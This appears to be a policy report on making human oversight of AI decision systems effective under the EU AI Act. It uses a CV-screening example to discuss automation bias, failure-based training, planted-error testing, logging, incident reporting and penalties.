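Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research with similar findings. Laypeople and doctors both deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Among doctors, deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. But a first reading made little difference in the radiology experiment with altered advice, and people in the face-matching experiment often gave up correct answers that they had guessed. Deciding first probably helps most when the person has good grounds for her decision,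 which is a reason to make recruiters write down theirs.

All of these experiments changed what people saw while they were deciding. They didn't test whether someone who practises this way for an afternoon keeps the habit when the screen shows recommendations immediately. If the employer wants the benefit in daily work, it should ask its supplier to hide the recommendation there too, at least for some applications. Medical schools are already trying out practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one for second-year students that combines a lecture on what AI can and can't do with practice on a web app with a chatbot.

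### Explanations and prompts on the screen

An explanation gives a recruiter something to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can raise trust in wrong recommendations.

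In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, which could explain the mixed results. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money they could earn by being right. A recruiter can quickly check the claim that a forklift licence is missing, but not a statement such as "low overall fit with the role profile". The trainer should therefore teach recruiters to treat every explanation as a claim to check against the CV, and to be wary of any they can't check.

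Prompts can also direct attention to particular cases. A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models from different families. Doctors who saw these prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

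This result is encouraging for case-specific prompts, although the gain could be small. The doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The traffic-light ratings also amount to a second opinion from other AI systems. If those systems miss the same errors as the first system, a green light could make a doctor less careful about the errors she most needs to catch.

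### Practice on failures

Letting people experience a failure works better than telling them failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

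In the test afterwards, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct alarms. Among students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. If recruiters in the CV example learned this way on live cases, the mistakes they learned from would harm rejected applicants.

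The practice had a narrow effect. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same team found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

Recruiters therefore need practice on both kinds of failure. The programme's 15 wrong recommendations train them not to follow bad advice. Recruiters also need exercises in which the software raises no alert, such as reviewing a day's dashboard figures from after the update that made two-column CVs unreadable.

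Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied what happens after the failure. They used a similar simulation with 88 students and warned all of them that the aid was not perfectly reliable. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
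|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, an early failure clearly reduced the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, but nearly all of the difference comes from those who had seen only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the groups differed by one student (three against two), which could easily be chance. The students' checking is a better sign that the effect lasted. Among those who had seen an early failure, checking declined more slowly than trust in the aid recovered. Over the two-hour session, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others.

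Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary checks. Four had opened every relevant reading but couldn't say correctly what they had seen, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. A log showing that a recruiter opened a CV therefore doesn't prove that she took it in. When she misses an error in training, the trainer should first ask her what was in the CV. If she can't remember the dates of the applicant's last job, she needs to read more slowly, and a lecture on automation bias won't help much.

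A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the two spacecraft experiments, which Manzey also co-authored, if "prevented" means eliminated. In those experiments, experience of failures made some errors less common, but even trained students continued to make them. The students were all young engineers in a simulation, so the size of the effect could be quite different for recruiters.

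### Lessons from airport screening

Airport security screeners have long practised on artificial threats during their real work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she gets a message that the threat was artificial, and she also gets a message if she misses it. Without this practice, screeners would almost never see a bomb and would rarely find out about one they had missed. Recruiters likewise seldom learn which of their rejections were wrong.

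In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues studied what such practice teaches. Volunteers searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions and became faster and more accurate. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife, but no better at searching the bag. When the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives, performance fell.

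If reading CVs is similar, a recruiter who practises only on two-column layouts may learn to spot those and miss a foreign qualification that the software doesn't recognise. The 15 wrong recommendations should cover as many kinds of failure as the supplier and employer know about. The analogy has limits, because a panel may disagree about whether an applicant deserved an interview, whereas a knife is either in the bag or not. The trainer should use disputed cases for discussion and leave them out of the scored exercises.

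If the exercise used the real error rate of one in 20, a set of 45 recommendations would contain only two or three errors, too few to learn from. Including 15 errors gives the recruiter more practice, but she may come to expect a mistake in every third case. She could finish with a longer run at the real rate to see how rarely a doubtful recommendation turns out to be wrong.

Feedback should cover mistaken overrides as well as missed errors. Otherwise the training may only make a recruiter flag outputs more often, and an employer that counted only the errors she caught would think her judgement had improved.

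### Rehearsing an override and a stop

Recruiters may know that they can override the system without knowing what happens when they do. In the rehearsal, each recruiter overrides a test applicant's rejection and checks that the email program has not sent a rejection email. They also pause the system, confirm that unscored applications are waiting and not marked as unsuccessful, phone the technical contact and start the fallback process. The supplier should provide a test copy of the software so that nobody practises on real applicants.

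Rehearsing a stop will show how long it takes. If the system sends 400 rejections evenly over an eight-hour day, 50 go out every hour. If a recruiter spends 45 minutes looking for the person who can authorise a stop, another 37 or 38 go out. Changing the rule that requires this authorisation would help more than teaching her to find the person faster.

Bainbridge (1983) gives a general reason to practise. She argues that an operator who has to take over from automation needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, because something has probably already gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. Stopping the CV-screening system increases a recruiter's workload unless the employer has a fallback process. The spacecraft experiments don't show how much rehearsal helps, because they measured whether students noticed a failure, not how well they had practised stopping the system.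 The case for rehearsal is mainly practical, since an hour's exercise can reveal a broken override before it harms an applicant.

### The entry test and refreshers

An employer that appoints overseers under Article 26(2) needs a way to check that they are competent. The entry test uses 100 recommended rejections, 20 of them wrong. The employer might require a recruiter to catch at least 12 of the 20 wrong rejections and override no more than eight of the 80 correct ones. It should set these limits before anyone takes the test, or it will be tempted to loosen them until everyone passes.

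A test of this size gives only a rough result. If a recruiter catches 14 of the 20 errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The test can identify someone who accepts nearly everything, but it can't reliably rank two recruiters who score 13 and 15. Errors are also four times as common in the test as in real cases, so she may catch a smaller share of them in her daily work. Reichenbach and colleagues set a useful precedent by admitting only students who had passed a 45-minute skills test, but they didn't compare them with students who had failed. Once recruiters pass, the employer can learn more about them by continuing to plant errors among their live cases.

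The Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training because systems and their uses change. A new version of the scoring model may score different CVs wrongly, and the drop in performance with unfamiliar knives suggests that earlier practice won't transfer completely. The employer should therefore retrain recruiters after a major update, before they start on a new kind of job, and after a long absence. It is harder to decide how often to repeat the training when nothing has changed. The longest session in the 2010 spacecraft experiment was about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts three months.

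### Loss of skill

Overseers can also lose the skills they gained in training because the system does the work for them. A recruiter who reads fewer CVs, or reads them alongside the system's recommendations, may gradually lose the judgement that qualified her to oversee it.

The most discussed evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). Four endoscopy centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

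The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. eWeek's headline, *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, is correct about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the decline.

The study can't establish that, because it was observational. The patients examined later without AI were different people from those examined earlier and may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired in the second period. Loss of skill remains a plausible explanation, and a drop of this size would matter to patients if it were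 real. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

In laboratory research reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory task. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid. This suggests that employers should worry more about lost skill when a system rejects applicants by itself than when recruiters still make each decision.

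The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Aviation has a precedent. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Budzyń and colleagues didn't test a remedy, so how much practice doctors need is a matter of judgement, and how much recruiters need is even more so.

In the CV example, the software could give each recruiter 20 applications a week with its recommendation hidden, 16 that it would reject and four that it would invite to interview. Reviewing them takes 80 minutes at four minutes each, but only the four interview cases are extra work, because the recruiter would have reviewed the other 16 anyway. The software should mix these applications into her normal queue, because a manager with a backlog will cancel practice that needs a free afternoon.

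## Testing whether oversight works and acting when it fails

An employer can appoint trained recruiters and give them four minutes per CV, and still not know how many of the 400 wrong rejections they catch. The short position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to judge whether an organisation meets the Act's oversight requirements: a checklist of the measures in place, and an empirical test of whether overseers detect bad outputs and act on them.

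### What a checklist can establish

A checklist turns Article 14 into statements that an auditor can quickly mark as true or false. Langer and colleagues' examples are that the overseer knows she tends to trust the system too much, that she has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button.

Every statement on the list can be true while a trained recruiter still accepts nearly all the wrong rejections. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift. Langer and colleagues also find it unclear how often an organisation should repeat the check, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

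For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's development and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of requirements and guiding questions for providers of recruitment software. Their example is a system that uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's provider may be unable to answer some of the questions because the model's developer keeps the details secret.

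An employer that sees such a gap before buying the software can ask for more information or choose another supplier. But Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, so they don't show that recruiters oversee a system well when its supplier gives good answers.

### Why an empirical test is hard

In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation. This produces direct evidence, but Langer and colleagues point out that it requires money and expertise in user studies. The result may not apply in another setting and may go out of date when the supplier updates the software or the employer hires new recruiters.

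With both methods, it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Psychological requirements, such as awareness of automation bias, are also hard for an auditor to measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. They expect the uncertainty to be worst for small businesses that can't afford a compliance department.

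The paper proposes combining the two methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. It also calls for technical standards that keep up with research, and for studies of what oversight requirements achieve in practice. It doesn't report a trial of the combined method.

Testing only when the checklist is unclear can miss failures of oversight. An employer whose recruiters approve everything may have a complete and clear checklist, so its oversight would never be tested empirically. It would be safer to expect at least a small test of every high-risk system and use the checklist to decide what to test. The supplier could run the expensive study once, and each employer could then check whether its own recruiters do about as well as those in the study.

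The Act gives some support to this emphasis on results. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's rights, it must require the provider or another responsible operator to remove the risk (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a version of the Act with the changes marked).

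### Planting errors in the queue

In the CV example, the employer could add 100 known wrong rejections, about five a day, to a month's queue of 8,000. These planted errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to 6.2%, so recruiters would work under nearly normal conditions. Reviewing the extra applications would take them 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Finding 100 suitable errors costs far more. Errors that recruiters have already caught are the cheapest source, but a test built from them would overstate how well recruiters spot errors. A random sample of past recommendations is fairer. At an error rate of 5%, a panel would have to read about 2,000 applications to find 100 errors. If three members each spent ten minutes on every application, this would take 1,000 hours and cost €30,000 at €30 an hour. A much cheaper option is for the panel to read a few hundred applications,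 learn what typical errors look like, and write fictitious applications with the same features, although invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

The planted errors should come from different stages of the system. Punzi and colleagues distinguish parsing, in which software extracts information from a CV, from scoring, in which it compares the applicant with the job. A recruiter can catch a parsing error by comparing the extracted dates with those on the CV, but she may need to know that a "materials coordinator" can run a warehouse to catch a scoring error. If she catches 80% of the parsing errors and 20% of the scoring errors, you can't tell from an average of 50% that she needs help only with scoring errors.

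The panel should judge each application without seeing the system's recommendation, because panel members can defer to it too. The employer should leave disputed applications out of the score, as in training. Recruiters should know that tests take place but not which applications are tests. A planted application should therefore be for a current vacancy, have a plausible date and use the same format as the others.

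A recruiter could catch all 100 planted errors by overriding every recommendation, so the hit rate should be read alongside the false-alarm rate. To measure the latter, the panel can review a random sample of the month's ordinary recommendations after the recruiters have decided on them. If the recruiters overrode 20 of 400 correct recommendations to reject, the false-alarm rate in the sample is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

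### How many planted errors are enough?

A test gives an estimate, and the 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If the employer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true hit rate. A simple formula for the interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of planted errors that recruiters caught and n is the number planted. If they caught 50 of 100, the interval is 0.5 ± 0.098, or about 40% to 60%. If they caught 10 of 20, the formula gives 28% to 72%, and the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 30% to 70%.

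| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Real errors caught, of 400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% | 120 to 280 |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 160 to 240 |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% | 180 to 220 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many planted errors. For most employers, 100 planted errors is a reasonable compromise, because it is enough to distinguish good review from nominal review, but not a 50% detection rate from a 55% one.

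The formula treats every planted error as an independent trial. If five recruiters each see 20 planted errors and some recruiters are better than others at catching them, the real uncertainty is greater. With a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same recruiter, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the interval widens to about 36% to 64%.

Comparisons between groups of applicants need even more test cases. Suppose the employer plants 50 wrong rejections of women and 50 of men to find out whether recruiters catch both equally often. If recruiters catch about half of them, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points between the two groups could easily be chance. The employer could combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion.

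The employer should also set a minimum catch rate before the test. Suppose it requires recruiters to catch at least half of the planted errors. If they catch 35 of 100, the interval is 26% to 45%, so the arrangement has clearly failed. If they catch 45, the interval is 36% to 55%, and the employer needs more planted errors to tell whether recruiters meet the minimum.

### The system alone and people alone

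To judge whether a hit rate of 50% is poor, the employer needs to compare the system without reviewers, recruiters without the system, and both together. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce errors and biases, so it could leave applicants worse off than the system alone would.

The applications that recruiters review each week with the recommendation hidden, to keep up their skills, can also measure their own judgement if the software picks them at random. No recruiter should see the same application twice. Suppose the results for the 8,000 recommended rejections, scaled up to a month, look like this:

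| Arrangement | Suitable applicants still rejected | Unsuitable applicants sent to interview |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 400 | 0 |
| Recruiters alone | 160 | 760 |
| Recruiters with the system | 200 | 380 |

Recruiters who use the system rescue 200 applicants whom the system alone would have rejected. Compared with recruiters working alone, they reject 40 more suitable applicants but send 380 fewer unsuitable ones to interview. If wrongly rejecting someone is more than 9.5 times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview, it would be better to hide the recommendation from recruiters. The employer would also need to examine the 2,000 applications that the system recommends for interview, because it can be wrong about those too.

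If the reviewed decisions are no better than the system's own, the employer is paying for oversight that does not reduce harm. The employer should check its own figures for this rather than wait for an inspector to find it.

### Keeping the test away from real applicants

The employer must never change a real applicant's recommendation for a test. If it turned 100 correct invitations into rejections and recruiters caught 50 of them, the other 50 applicants would lose their interviews because of the test. The planted cases should be fictitious, or copies of old applications without names or other identifying details. Old CVs are still personal data, and applicants sent them in to get a job, so the employer needs a legal basis for using them this way.

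If a recruiter moves a fictitious applicant to interview, that applicant could take a real applicant's place. Each fictitious application therefore needs a hidden marker that keeps it out of the interview calendar, the email program and the hiring statistics. If the supplier retrains the system on recruiters' decisions, the marker must also keep these applications out of the training data. The employer should first put about ten fictitious applications through the whole process and confirm that no one else is affected.

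As soon as the recruiter has made her decision, the software can show her that the application was a test, as airport screening software does. This gives her feedback and keeps her from phoning an applicant who doesn't exist.

Planting errors is harder to justify in urgent work. A fictitious scan could delay a real patient's diagnosis, and a planted face match could send officers after a passer-by. In these settings, the organisation should test staff on recorded cases in a separate session. Staff will then know they are being tested and may do better than usual, so the result is more likely to overstate their normal performance than to understate it.

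To treat the recruiters fairly as well, the employer should tell them and their representatives in advance that it plants errors, and should use the results to improve the job. A few misses out of 20 are little basis for disciplining anyone. Knowing about the tests may make recruiters more careful. If the employer plants a few errors every month, that extra care may last and benefit real applicants.

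### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Many employers will find it easier to count overrides than to plant errors. But the override rate depends on the system's error rate and the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, so employers can't work out all three from it alone. In each row of this table, the recruiters override 80 of 8,000 recommended rejections, or 1%.

| Situation | Wrong rejections recommended | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong rejections left |
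|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good system, excellent reviewers | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| System in the example, inattentive reviewers | 400 | 80 | 0 | 320 |
| System in the example, random overrides | 400 | 4 | 76 | 396 |

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. A target such as "override at least 5%" would make things worse, because a recruiter could meet it by picking applications at random.

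Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate itself. If overrides fall from 7% to 1% in the month after a manager introduces a bonus for speed, the bonus is a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in the software. The employer should then look at the decisions themselves.

### Better signs between tests

**Time per case** is easy to record and can show that a review wasn't careful. A recruiter who accepts a rejection after eight seconds can't have read an 800-word CV. A long time is less conclusive, because she may have left the page open while doing something else. The employer should count the decisions that took less than a minute, since a few long breaks can raise the average enough to hide them.

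**Agreement between blind and informed reviews** shows how much the recommendation changes people's decisions. Suppose two recruiters review the same 200 applications, and the employer chooses at random which of them sees the system's recommendation. If the informed reviews agree with the system 95% of the time and the blind ones 80%, seeing the recommendation has raised agreement by 15 percentage points. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because the system may be right. If the recruiters disagree about 40 applications, a panel of three can settle those in 20 hours of work, much less than reading all 200 would take.

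**Reversals on appeal** come from real cases. If 200 rejected applicants complain and a second recruiter reverses 40 of the rejections, the employer has found 40 errors that its first review missed. A reversal rate of zero may mean the original decisions were excellent, or that the person handling complaints confirms everything. Most rejected applicants never complain, so reversals can show that a problem exists but not how large it is.

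Somebody has to be able to act on these signs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and redesign the system or the work around it. They also describe a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. A recruiter can't cut her own workload, so the test results should go to someone outside the recruitment team who can.

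### Logs

Most of these signs depend on the system's logs, its automatic records of events. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 specifies what logs must contain. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the article has no such list for CV screening, an employer should ask before buying whether the log records who decided each case, when that person opened the CV, what the system recommended, which version of the software was running and whether an override took effect. Without a record of whether overrides took effect,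 the employer couldn't discover that the email program was ignoring them.

Article 26(6), in the European Commission's edition, will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an employer that tests its recruiters once a year, or for an applicant who complains after eight months. But the logs contain personal data about applicants and recruiters, so the employer can't keep everything forever. It could delete identifying details after a set period and keep the statistics.

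The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a logging standard, prEN 18229-1. Their May 2026 draft has separate headings for events that support the provider's monitoring and events that help the deployer monitor the system's operation. Other headings cover storage, privacy and, for biometric systems, the people involved in review. The draft is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a supplier that follows the final standard may still need to add logging for events that matter only in recruitment.

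### Monitoring and suspension

Article 26(5) will require the employer to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the supplier. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include effective oversight, so the supplier needs to know if a test shows that recruiters miss most errors. Under the amended Article 72, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the supplier's monitoring plan, three months before the duties start for CV screening.

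The employer must suspend use of the system when it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk as defined in Article 79(1). Broadly, this means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The employer must also inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

Suppose the supplier states in its instructions that recruiters who spend four minutes per CV catch half of the errors. The employer follows the instructions, plants 100 errors and finds that its recruiters catch only 20. The confidence interval of 13% to 29% is well below 50%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The employer should at least tell the supplier, and if most of the missed errors affect women or older applicants, it has a strong reason to suspend the system.

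If the recruiters instead had only 30 seconds per CV, the employer was not following the instructions, so the suspension duty, as worded, may not apply. But Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to the instructions, so the employer would have to restore the four minutes or stop using the system.

### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly rejecting one applicant because the system misread a CV would not normally qualify. If a software update led the system to reject applicants because they had taken maternity leave, the rejections could well breach EU equality law and count as a serious incident.

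After a serious incident, the employer must immediately inform the supplier, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under Article 73, the supplier must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the supplier or, where applicable, the employer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier can send an incomplete report first. If the employer can't reach the supplier, the reporting rules apply to the employer with the necessary adjustments.

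The supplier must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A supplier that overwrites a faulty update before then could therefore break the law. It would do better to pause the system, keep a copy of the faulty version and then report.

### Impact assessments and explanations

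Article 27 will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council using the same software as the private employer in the example would have to do this assessment, but the employer normally would not.

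The council would have to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, whom it may affect and what harm it could cause. It would also have to describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including its complaints procedure. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the information when circumstances change. Since the Omnibus, it can refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

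The article requires a description of oversight but no evidence that it works. A council could truthfully write that a trained officer reviews every rejection and not know that she misses 95% of the errors. The assessment becomes much more useful if the council includes test results and states how poor they must be before it acts.

For most Annex III systems, Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on the system's output the right to ask the deployer for an explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in that person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

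A rejected applicant could learn, for example, that the system gave her a low score for a missing licence and that a recruiter accepted the recommendation. If she has the licence, she can point out the mistake, although Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision. The employer can explain the decision accurately only if it recorded what the recruiter did. If the log shows that the recruiter spent eight seconds on her application, the employer would mislead her by describing this as "careful human review".

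### Who would inspect and what they could fine

Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority. Different bodies will supervise different sectors, as Osborne Clarke's amended text sets out.

| System or user | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV screening by a private employer | A national market surveillance authority |
| Credit scoring by a regulated bank | Normally the national financial supervisor |
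| High-risk systems for police, border control or justice | The data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Systems used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they use. If the screening tool's supplier built its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise the supplier. A national authority would still supervise the employer, unless the employer and supplier belonged to the same group. If oversight failed, the AI Office could therefore examine the screen design while the national authority examined the recruiters' workload.

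National authorities can demand a provider's documentation and the data it used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods haven't been enough. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to an authority under Article 85. EU whistleblowing rules protect people who report infringements, and could protect a recruiter who reports that her manager told her to approve everything.

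Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that sells a system without the required oversight features. For smaller companies the lower of the two amounts applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, the category just above small and medium-sized firms. At a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €3 million for a small mid-cap and €15 million for an employer outside these categories. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

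Breaches of Articles 27 and 86 aren't on the list that carries the €15 million maximum fine. Member states must still provide penalties for them, but have more freedom over the amounts. They also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council might face a much smaller fine than a private employer, or no fine at all.

When setting a fine, an authority must consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the organisation did to reduce the harm. An employer that found a fault, reported it and corrected it would therefore be in a better position than one whose logs contain thousands of approvals made in eight seconds each. Employers have to monitor the system anyway, so it would be unwise to avoid testing for fear that a poor result in their files might prove they knew about the problem.

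No authority can enforce the high-risk duties before they apply, which for CV screening is 2 December 2027. The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 72, 73, 86 and 99, but they can't affect high-risk systems until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. An employer that starts testing now can find out how many errors its recruiters miss, and change their workload or the software, before an inspector can ask for the results under these rules.

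## When human review is not enough

Suppose a test shows that recruiters miss most of the system's wrong rejections even with enough time and training. The employer can keep relying on their review, change the system or stop using it. Relying on review is tempting because the employer can keep the software, and laws that require human oversight can make this look like the responsible choice.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

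Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision. The other seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

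All of these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, and Green disputes that assumption for each approach. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

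Guidance on meaningful involvement usually calls for reviewers to understand the algorithm, feel free to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information. Green answers that explanations can raise people's trust in wrong advice and that judges were already free to disagree. He also cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, a change people tend not to notice in themselves.

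Requiring human oversight that doesn't work can do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

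Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on the use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Green concludes that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or, if they can't, stop using it.

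Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is broader than the evidence supports. In the study of knee scans, clinicians made far fewer mistakes with AI than without it. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. However, his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. If review works in some places and fails in others, an organisation needs to find out whether its own review works before relying on it.

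### Justifying the system before using it

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and then obtain public approval before using it.

The written report would first address whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the software became. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He counts an algorithm as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and outsiders can examine its code and training data, with a higher standard for higher-stakes decisions.

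| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
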